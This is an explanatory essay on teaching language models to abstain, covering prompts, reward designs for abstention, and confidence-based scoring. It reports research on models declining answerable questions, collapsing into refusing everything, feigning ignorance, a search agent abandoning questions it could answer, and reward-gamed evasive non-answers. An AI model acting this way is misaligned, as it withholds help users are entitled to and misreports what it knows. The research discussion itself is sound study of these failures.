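If models fail to say "I don't know" partly because training suppresses it, a prompt should be able to bring some of it back. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* with questions about images. They took exam questions in science, medicine and engineering and made about half unanswerable, for example by covering part of a diagram or rewriting the question to require information that wasn't provided.

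The standard prompt allowed models to abstain. A stricter one urged them to abstain and stated the consequences of wrong answers. The researchers also tried asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 alongside the answer. Each table cell gives the share of answerable questions the model got right, then the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstained.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
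| Standard | 60.7%, 1.2% | 68.3%, 4.9% |
| Standard, with confidence rating | 57.7%, 26.6% | 62.8%, 39.0% |
| Strict | 59.7%, 41.7% | 61.8%, 37.2% |
| Strict, with confidence rating | 56.7%, 56.7% | 60.8%, 42.3% |

The strict prompt raised Claude's abstention on unanswerable questions by about 40 points and lowered its accuracy on the others by only 1 point. GPT-5's abstention rose by 32 points and its accuracy fell by 6.5. The models must have been able to recognise many of the unanswerable questions under the standard prompt too, but they almost never said so. Asking for a confidence rating had a similar effect, even though that request didn't tell them to abstain.

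Even with these prompts, Claude at best still answered 43% of the questions that had no answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models tended to abstain when evidence was absent, but tried to make sense of evidence that was degraded or contradictory. A model that settles on a reading of a blurred diagram is more like the students who were sure about Sydney than like a model that is uncertain but doesn't say so.

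Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer increased abstention further, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions much more. With the standard prompt, a pair of Claude models abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable questions but got only 38.2% of the answerable ones right. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that developers need to train models to abstain and can't rely on better prompts or more agents.

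A milder prompt only gives the model the option of saying it can't tell. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked questions about people's preferences, some of which couldn't be answered from the information given. For instance, someone's ranking of individual items may not show which of two bundles they would prefer. Four models nearly always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained nothing else and the other bundle had 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

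The researchers then tried adding "if known" to the question, or listing "there is not enough information to decide" among several options. Both helped on some tasks, and the list of options helped more. But on questions about whether someone preferred one item to another, the effect of the extra option varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at spotting questions without an answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the option even when the answer followed from the information.

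## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

Prompting gets models to admit ignorance only some of the time, so developers also try to train them to do it. The most direct way is to include such admissions in the demonstrations. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer each training question once and sorted the questions by whether it got them right. In the paper's main method, every demonstration keeps the correct answer and ends with "I am sure" if the model got the question right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. Later researchers often use the same name for a blunter version, which replaces the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model was wrong.

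These labels describe the model as it was before training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that they are costly to collect and specific to one version of the model. A label goes out of date if training teaches the model an answer or makes it forget one. Reinforcement learning can work without such labels, because the model writes new replies throughout training and a grader scores each one. The reward for abstaining then depends on the scoring rule.

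### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a ternary reward, which gives a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Under this reward, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. For comparison, they also trained models with a binary reward, which gives a correct answer 1 point and any other reply, including an abstention, −1.

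To get a reply's group-relative advantage, Wei and colleagues divide its distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question, and one is correct, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". Under the ternary reward, the rewards add up to −4, so their average is −0.5. The correct answer is 1.5 above the average, each abstention is 0.5 above it, and each wrong answer is 0.5 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, √(4/8), or about 0.71. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives advantages of 2.12 for the correct answer, 0.71 for each abstention and −0.71 for each wrong answer. The table compares this group with one in which five replies are correct, one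 is wrong and two are abstentions.

| | 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions: binary | Ternary | 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions: binary | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +2.65 | +2.12 | +0.77 | +0.71 |
| Wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.71 | −1.29 | −2.12 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 | −1.29 | −0.71 |

Under the binary reward, training discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers. Under the ternary reward, an abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and training encourages it. When right answers outnumber wrong ones, training discourages abstentions, but less than wrong answers. Wei and colleagues' own formula therefore gives abstentions a positive advantage in some groups that include a correct answer, although they describe all such groups as penalising abstention.

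The two rewards also differ when no reply is correct. If six replies are wrong and two are abstentions, the model learns nothing from them under the binary reward. Under the ternary reward, each abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. These figures would be the same if an abstention earned only 0.05 more than a wrong answer, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the gap's size. Even a small reward for abstaining can therefore have a large effect on questions the model keeps getting wrong.

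### What the ternary reward changed

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions from CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They ran each experiment with and without retrieved documents that might contain the answer. The table shows Llama's average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions across the four sets. The relabelled demonstrations are the blunter version of R-Tuning.

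| Training | Without documents: right, wrong, abstained | With documents: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32, 53, 15 | 38, 54, 8 |
| Relabelled demonstrations | 20, 34, 47 | 40, 49, 11 |
| Binary reward | 37, 63, 0 | 52, 48, 0 |
| Ternary reward | 31, 21, 49 | 44, 19, 37 |

With the binary reward, the model got the most questions right but almost stopped abstaining, despite a prompt instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. With the ternary reward, it gave 6 to 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than with the binary reward, and 29 to 43 fewer wrong ones.

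Without documents, the model trained on relabelled demonstrations abstained about as often as the one trained with the ternary reward, but it got far fewer questions right. It did even worse on school mathematics, which neither model had seen in this training, abstaining on 91% of problems and solving 2%. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 3% and solved 85%.

After ternary training, Qwen abstained much more often. When given no documents, it abstained on about 69% of questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 23% to 19%. Larger models improved less. For Llama 3.3 70B, training cut wrong answers from 29% to 21% and left correct answers at about 51%.

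### What an abstention should be worth

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *r*, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. When Wei and colleagues raised *r* from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 with Llama on CRAG, abstention increased from 15% to 24% and then 34%. Wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%, and correct answers fell from 58% to 57% and then 51%.

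They recommend *r* = 0 because it gave the highest score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones. But that score counts an abstention as 0, so it favours a model trained on the same rule. If each abstention earned half a point in the test too, the model trained with *r* = 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best value of *r* depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the experiment can't determine.

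In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models and tasks. They gave two small models medical exam questions with four possible answers, plus "I don't know" as a fifth option. The second column of the table gives the threshold that each reward implies, and the result cells give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

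| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options scored as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, Granite stopped answering. It had previously answered a little under half the questions correctly, so a 65% threshold would rule out most of its answers unless it could tell which ones were likely to be right. Qwen, which knew more, still answered 59% of the questions at that reward and got about four fifths of those right. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

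The same method failed on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of the problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention. Training can't reinforce a reply that the model never produces. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite did not abstain at all, though it had become better at the mathematics.

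Jha and colleagues then tried teaching Granite to say "I don't know" before reinforcement learning, using demonstrations in which the phrase replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. When it did answer, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 66% for the model that never abstained. The random demonstrations probably harmed its mathematics more than abstaining helped.

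### Taking difficulty into account

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the model would have answered the question correctly every time or never. Several research groups therefore use the sampled replies to estimate how hard each question is for the model.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's success rate *p* as the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − *p* but gives up an expected gain of *p*, so its value is set at 1 − 2*p*. An abstention is therefore worth 1 point if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

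When Pan and colleagues used this value directly as the reward, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the ternary reward. On hard questions, highly rewarded abstentions raise the group's average, which lowers the advantage of the rare correct answer. They therefore kept the ternary reward and added 1 − 2*p* to the abstentions' advantages afterwards, leaving those of the other replies unchanged. In the first worked example, one of six attempts is correct, so each abstention's advantage rises by 0.67 to about 1.37. In the second, it falls from −0.71 to about −1.37.

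The change strengthens the incentive but leaves the threshold at 50%, the same as under the ternary reward. An attempt is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, which is less than 1 − 2*p* only when *p* is below 50%.

The measured benefit was small. Pan and colleagues gave each model a single score that combined how many unanswerable questions it declined with how many of its abstentions were warranted. Their method beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 question sets. They report the best results in five of six categories, but this includes ties and counts a win with either of two models. They ran each version only once. Adding 0.3 times the correction did worse than adding none or 0.5 times, which suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as the improvement.

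In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a more serious problem. Under the ternary reward, their models abstained more and more early in training, and one ended up abstaining on every question. Most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so training kept reinforcing "I don't know" before the model had found answers it was capable of giving. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of this collapse into abstention.

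Under their reward, a question counts as one the model can answer if at least one reply in the group is correct. Correct answers then earn 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no reply is correct, abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers earn −1. In the first worked example, the single correct answer would reduce the advantage of each abstention from 0.71 to −0.38, the same as for a wrong answer.

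This reward encourages the model to answer even when its answer is probably wrong. Suppose seven of the eight replies are attempts, each with probability *p* of being right. If the eighth reply is also an attempt, it earns 1 point with probability *p*. If it is an abstention, it earns 1 point only if all seven attempts fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁷. The two probabilities are equal when *p* is about 20%, so the model gains by answering whenever *p* is higher than that. Under the ternary reward, the threshold is 50%.

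Gao and colleagues also split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which lets the model improve its answers without being encouraged to abstain. In the second, all questions use the new reward. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

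| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7, 55.3, 6.0 | 23.0, 44.5, 32.5 |
| Correct or not | 56.3, 43.7, 0.0 | 37.0, 63.0, 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9, 11.5, 53.6 | 11.9, 5.1, 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7, 16.7, 40.6 | 26.3, 24.2, 49.5 |

KARL kept more correct answers than the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rank it first using a reliability score that penalizes abstaining too much. KARL also beats the ternary reward on right answers minus wrong ones in seven of their eight comparisons on factual and science questions. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where the ternary reward scores 6.8 and KARL scores 2.1.

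The mixture in the first stage was essential. When all the questions in that stage used the reward for correct answers alone, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage because, like Granite, it no longer produced any abstentions for training to reward.

### Search agents that give up

An assistant that can search has another reason to abstain, since saying "not enough information" takes much less work than searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. When an abstention also earned 0, the model got 49% of questions right and rarely abstained. When an abstention earned 0.05, the model abstained 99.9% of the time and got nothing right.

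A reward of 0.05 should make abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%, and the model could do far better than that. But at the start of training it could seldom complete a search, so most groups would have contained only failures and abstentions. In those groups, by the arithmetic above, a reward of 0.05 encourages abstention as strongly as a full point. Demonstrations of successful searches made the model less prone to excessive abstention. After training on 5,000 of them, it abstained on only 24% of questions, even with a reward of 0.2.

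To keep the model searching, the researchers set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. They first estimate *p*, the chance that a version trained without abstention would answer correctly, and then set the reward to 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *p* is above 50%. With γ at 0.2, this threshold drops to about 25%. During training, they also lower the reward for abstaining if the model abstains more than these estimates predict, and raise it if the model abstains less.

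When training started from the demonstrations, a model with γ at 0.2 got about 53 of 100 questions right and 28 wrong, and abstained on 19. With no reward for abstaining, it got 55 right and 44 wrong. Setting γ to 0.2 therefore avoided 16 wrong answers and lost about 2 correct ones, a much better trade-off than most of the others here. The fixed reward of 0.2 avoided about as many wrong answers but lost 6 correct ones.

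### Better abstention or better answers

A model can make fewer errors because it declines questions it would have got wrong, or because training has improved its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated these effects by comparing methods when they answered the same share of questions, using three models and three sets of factual questions. They let the original model answer everything, then withheld its least confident answers until the number left matched the number given by the model trained with the ternary reward. They measured confidence by sampling several answers to each question and checking how much their meanings varied.

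On average, about 84% of the questions that the trained model declined were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with about 85% for the confidence filter. The trained model still made fewer errors, but only because its answers had improved. About 16% of its abstentions were on questions the original model had got right, though that model may have guessed some of the answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and afterwards added a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct, to filter the answers. When both methods answered the same share of questions, 26.0% of the answers that passed the filter were wrong, compared with 26.9% for the model trained with the standard ternary reward. The filter's advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3 8B. On the other two models, the ternary reward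 did slightly better on average.

A filter is also easier to adjust. A developer can set a higher confidence threshold for medical questions than for film trivia without retraining anything. If the model has instead been trained to abstain, adjusting for how serious errors are generally means retraining or replacing it, as He and colleagues note. Even retraining may not help much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the ternary reward's value for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases.

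This seems to contradict the medical exam results, where a similar change took Granite from never abstaining to always abstaining. The type of question may explain the difference. Eight blind guesses among four options include a correct one about 90% of the time, and in a group with a correct answer, the size of the abstention reward affects the advantages. On obscure open questions, many groups contain no correct answer, and in those groups the size of the reward cancels out.

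A probe can also stop a model partway through its reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the probe estimates the chance of eventual success as the model writes, and the program ends the attempt when that chance falls below the reward for abstaining. One small model solved hard mathematics problems 16% of the time. When the program abstained on 90% of these problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for baseline methods.

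These results weaken the case for teaching abstention through rewards, but a filter doesn't remove the model's tendency to guess. Without the filter, the model, which was trained only for accuracy, hardly ever says "I don't know".

### Whether feigned ignorance can pay

A grader with an answer key can't check whether a model that says "I don't know" is telling the truth, so a model that withholds the answer gets the same reward as one that lacks it. Under the ternary reward, a model that is sure of a correct answer normally scores one point less by feigning ignorance than by answering. This safeguard can fail in several ways.

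A poor grader can teach a model to abstain too often. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and the grader wrongly rejects a share *e* of correct answers, a model that always answers correctly receives 1 − 2*e* on average. This is less than the reward for abstaining once *e* passes 50%. Wei and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced the language model that graded replies with a simple rule-based program. The trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right, although it had answered nearly half of them correctly before training. They attribute this to the program's failure to recognise partly correct answers and other fine distinctions.

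Out-of-date labels can also reward a model for saying "I don't know" when it knows the answer. In one variant of TruthRL, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question before training and marked the question as unknown if all were wrong. For those questions, "I don't know" earned 1 point and every other reply −1. If the model later learned an answer, it would lose a point for giving it. Adding these labels to the ternary reward lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2, and Wei and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the labels staying fixed while the model changed.

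KARL avoids this by checking for correct answers throughout training, but its reward has a different loophole. If all eight replies are "I don't know", none is correct, so each earns 1 point. A model that abstained on everything would earn as much as one that answered everything correctly. Eight identical replies all have an advantage of zero, so comparing them wouldn't push a model towards this behavior or away from it. In practice, a model that Gao and colleagues trained on this reward from the start abstained on half the questions.

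The search agent comes closest to strategic abstention, since it gave up on questions it could have learned to answer. Its reply of "not enough information" may still have accurately described the evidence it had, because it hadn't searched properly, but the reply was misleading about what it could have found.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies another kind of unverifiable claim. In its setup, training rewards a model for declaring a statement derivable, or a program correct, without proof and whether or not the declaration is true. Models that were better at producing checkable certificates bluffed less. By analogy, a model might feign ignorance less once it is good at answering, which would support training answers first and abstention second, as KARL does. None of these studies tested this directly.

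Non-answers can also become more common when the reward doesn't depend on whether the model answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The share of replies with a properly stated answer fell from 90% to 11%. The model may have learned to evade the questions, or its answers may have been cut off, because the replies had grown until they hit the length limit. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell which explanation is right. In either case, the model gave long non-answers without admitting that it didn't know.

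Researchers could look for feigned ignorance by measuring over-abstention or by using a probe to find answers the model was withholding. They would need further evidence to show that the model was feigning ignorance rather than underestimating what it knew.

### From quizzes to conversation

Most of these experiments used short questions with one accepted answer, and the prompts usually included an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. As with stated penalties, a model could learn to abstain only when the prompt mentions abstaining. Good results on question sets the model never trained on don't rule this out, because those prompts included the same instruction.

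The rewards are also the same for all abstentions, so a bare "I don't know" earns as much as one that explains what is missing and suggests where to look, even though users rate explained non-answers higher, at least when they are rare. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the clarifying questions and partial answers that are possible in real conversations. Gao and colleagues say that their three grades don't suit long replies, in which some claims may be right and others wrong.

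Most of the graders were language models, whose mistakes affect both training and testing. Pan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that had agreed with human judgements about 82% of the time in earlier work. Wei and colleagues checked their results on CRAG with three larger graders, which each marked 18% to 20% of answers wrong. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the improvement came from exploiting one grader's mistakes, though all three could make the same mistakes.

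The evidence comes mainly from open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial assistants. Wei and colleagues' results with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggest that the method still works at larger sizes but has fewer errors left to remove. Across the four question sets with documents, their 70-billion-parameter model gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 (21% compared with 28%) but also fewer correct ones (51% compared with 65%).

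Researchers at Meta helped develop TruthRL, and researchers at Alibaba worked on the search agent, but both papers report experiments on open models, not the training of a commercial assistant. The fall in hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could have come from a ternary reward, new demonstrations, different preference ratings or a filter. It's impossible to tell from test scores alone which of these OpenAI used.

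## When abstention rewards collapse, and training confidence reports instead

One of the models that Gao and colleagues trained with a ternary reward ended up declining every question, although such a reward should teach a model to answer the questions it will probably get right and decline the rest. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action* how this can happen even to a model that knows many of the answers.

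### How hard questions silence easy ones

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and declining to answer scores 0. Answering is then better than declining only when the model is at least 82% likely to be right. Four fifths of the training questions are hard, and the model would get 25% of them right. The rest are easy, and it would get 95% right. Answering a hard question scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 4.5, or about −3.13 points on average, and answering an easy one scores about 0.73. A model that answers everything therefore averages −2.36 points per question, and one that declines everything averages 0. The best policy, answering only the easy questions, averages about 0.15.

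To reach that policy, the model has to treat easy and hard questions differently, but the same parameters affect its replies to both. An update that makes it less willing to answer hard questions tends to make it less willing to answer easy ones too. Updates from easy questions have the opposite effect, but there are fewer easy questions and each has a weaker effect, so the model becomes less willing to answer overall.

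Che and colleagues show that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting behaviour, which should pull the model back towards answering, weakens just when it is needed to keep the model from abstaining on every question.

In their theory, the model answers with probability *p*, and training adjusts the log-odds *v* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If answering earns *m* points on average, the reward pushes *v* with a force of

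*p*(1 − *p*) × *m*

and the penalty for drifting pulls it back with a force of

*p*(1 − *p*) × β(*v*₀ − *v*)

where *v*₀ is the starting value and β is the strength of the penalty. Both forces contain *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks to almost nothing as *p* approaches 0. The table applies these formulas to the example above, for a model that starts out answering 88% of questions, with β at 0.01. For simplicity, it assumes that *p* is the same for every question.

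| Chance of answering | Average reward | Push towards declining | Pull back towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −2.07 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.18 | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | −0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |

At every stage, the training signal away from collapse is much weaker than the signal toward it. By the last row both are close to zero, so the model can still change, but only very slowly.

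The average reward rises all the way down the table because a model that answers less often loses fewer points. A developer who watched only the reward would see it climb from −2.07 towards 0 and level off, much as it would near the end of successful training. Plotting coverage as well would show that the model was answering fewer questions.

### What the collapse requires

The collapse starts only if answering every question loses points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the correctness threshold. In the example, average accuracy is 39% and the threshold is 82%. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold would be 33%, so the collapse would not start.

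For collapse to occur, the model must also choose during training whether to abstain, and the questions must share the parameters that control this choice. Che and colleagues show that a model with a separate setting for each question would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the hard ones. Their theory also assumes a limit on how strongly the model's estimate of a question's difficulty can override its general willingness to answer. Without that limit, the model can start answering again much sooner.

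Collapse also requires a fairly weak penalty for drifting, but the penalty usually is weak. For a model that starts out answering 88% of questions, the usual form of the penalty for declining everything is only about 2.1β, or 0.02 points when β is 0.01. Che and colleagues estimate that β would have to exceed about 0.12 before the penalty outweighed what such a model gains by declining everything, whereas typical values are between 0.001 and 0.05. Reversing the direction in which developers measure the drift would make the penalty prohibitively large, but this isn't the standard method.

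### How a penalty of 9 becomes a penalty of 1

Wei and colleagues divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, which can remove the effect of a reward gap's size. When answers become rare, this division also removes the effect of the penalty's size.

Suppose a model writes eight replies: seven say "I don't know" and one gives a wrong answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, the average reward is −1.125, so the wrong answer is 7.875 points below average. Dividing by the standard deviation, 2.98, gives an advantage of −2.65. If the penalty is 1, the wrong answer is 0.875 points below average and the standard deviation is 0.33, which again gives −2.65. A lone right answer gets +2.65. In a group of *G* replies, the size of the lone answer's advantage is √(*G* − 1), whatever the penalty.

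Right and wrong answers now count equally, as if the penalty were 1. If a lone answer has probability *q* of being right, its average advantage is 2.65 × (2*q* − 1), which is positive when *q* is above 50%. Under a penalty of 4.5, an answer that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.65 points on average, but its average advantage is +1.06, so training encourages the model to give an answer that the developer's rule was meant to discourage.

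This happens only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. Otherwise, the designed threshold still applies. If the model would get a question right 70% of the time, training therefore lowers its answering rate until answers become very rare, then pushes the rate back up. Che and colleagues predict that the rate will settle at roughly 1/*G*, so group size, not the penalty, determines how often the model answers such questions.

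They checked part of this by training a four-parameter rule for when a real model should answer, without changing the model itself. Once answers had become rare, training pushed the rule equally hard with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answering rate at which the behaviour changed fell by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

### A model that stopped giving answers it knew

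To test the collapse itself, Che and colleagues trained all 1.5 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. As in the example, the model usually got 80% of the questions wrong and got the other 20% right at least 90% of the time, and each wrong answer lost it 4.5 points. The model had to begin each reply with a marker for either answering or declining, so the researchers could directly read its probability of answering. They didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so that step can't have caused the result.

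They then measured how likely the model was to answer 500 easy questions it had not trained on. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

The control runs repeated the originals but removed the effect of rewards on the hard questions, while keeping the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. Losses on the hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering the easy ones in the original runs. At the end of those runs, the measured push from the reward was exactly zero and the pull back to the starting model was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

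A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version began differently. Before training, when given the option to decline, the model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering the easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the control, that probability rose to 0.93 within ten steps and reached 1.000 soon after.

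The larger model's median probability of answering returned to 1.0 some time between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The theory allows for this recovery because, even while answers are rare, training slowly concentrates them on the easier questions. Once the remaining answers earn points on average, training starts to favor answering again. But the recovery was only partial, with a mean probability of 0.65, and a developer might well have ended training long before it began.

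### Collapse elsewhere, and training that avoided it

Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They tested one family of models and made the models choose between two markers, so they haven't shown what happens when a model can decline in its own words, perhaps after some reasoning.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model reasoned first, then wrote either a solution or "I don't know". With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. A high abstention rate partway through training may therefore be temporary. These runs had no penalty for drifting, so a model can evidently collapse without one.

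In *Honesty Is a Race*, the model's accuracy before training roughly predicted which penalties for wrong answers would make it stop answering. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70% of school mathematics problems right when it answered, so answering everything would lose points with any penalty above 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With a penalty about four times that size, two runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of problems. With a penalty of about 2.9, it kept answering, possibly because its accuracy improved before it could learn to stop.

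That suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves. The paper tested a similar schedule on a logic task in which models could bluff, but not on abstention. Models trained first under a generous reward and then under a harsher one were honest on 78% to 82% of the relevant problems, compared with 20% to 47% for those trained under the harsher reward from the start.

Ternary rewards have also worked without a collapse, notably for Wei and colleagues and for Pan and colleagues. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because both groups already used a penalty of 1, so an effective penalty of 1 changed nothing for them. With that penalty, a model that answers everything loses points only if it is right less than half the time, and curated questions or retrieved documents may have kept accuracy above half. Che and colleagues add that a rising reward would not have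 ruled out a collapse.

This explanation is plausible, but they didn't check how accurate the models were on those training questions. Wei and colleagues' Llama model got more test questions wrong than right before training, when it answered without documents. If its training questions were about as hard, answering all of them would have lost points. Yet after training, it still answered about half of the test questions. Perhaps it could already distinguish easy questions from hard ones well enough to avoid the collapse.

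It is also unclear how often real training data would meet the condition. Che and colleagues point out that most models scored below zero when AA-Omniscience launched, but newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 score well above zero.

### Scoring confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports how likely its answer is to be right, and the reward depends on both. Once the model is in use, a program shows the answer only if the reported confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise shows a message that the assistant doesn't know.

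The model needs an incentive to report its confidence accurately. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, provides one. It is the squared difference between the reported confidence *c* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (*c* − outcome)²

Developers subtract the Brier score from the reward because a lower score is better. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model reports 70%, it loses 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, an average of 0.21. If it reports 90%, it loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, an average of 0.25. Reporting 50% also loses 0.25. No report has a lower average loss than the true 70%, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

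On its own, however, the Brier score can reward deliberate mistakes. An answer with a 30% chance of being right loses an average of 0.21 even when the model reports its confidence accurately, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence loses nothing. Adding points for correctness fixes this, as the table shows for a model that always reports its true confidence.

| Chance of being right | Brier score only | With 1 point for a right answer | With 2 points for a right answer |
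|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a better answer always earns more when correctness is worth 1 point. Che and colleagues recommend more than 1 point, because with exactly 1 a model that is almost always wrong gains very little by improving slightly. Going from 0% to 10% accuracy earns it 0.01 points, compared with 0.11 if a correct answer is worth 2.

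Not every proper scoring rule can be combined with correctness in this way. The logarithmic score, another common rule, sets no limit on the loss for a confident mistake. With 1 point for a right answer, an answer with a 10% chance of being right would average about −0.23, so a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence would again score higher.

This reward also gives a model no reason to pretend not to know an answer. A correct answer reported with 10% confidence earns 0.19 points, compared with 1 point at 100% confidence. Because every reply contains an answer, the model can't reduce its penalty by declining to answer, so the score keeps pushing its confidence towards the actual probability that the answer is correct, even when that confidence is very low.

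That last property disappears if developers build the threshold into training. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the score constant for any confidence below 75%, so reporting low confidence accurately no longer improved the model's score. Its confidence on questions it should have declined then settled at 74.99%, and under some settings ended up above 75%.

### How well confidence training works

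Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a combined reward, 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier score, and compared it with the same model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards. They trained one pair of models on questions about a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts, and another pair on mathematics problems. They then measured calibration error, the average gap in percentage points between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. Each cell gives the result for right-or-wrong rewards first, then for the combined reward.

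| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph questions | Similar questions | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 |
| Paragraph questions | Six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 |
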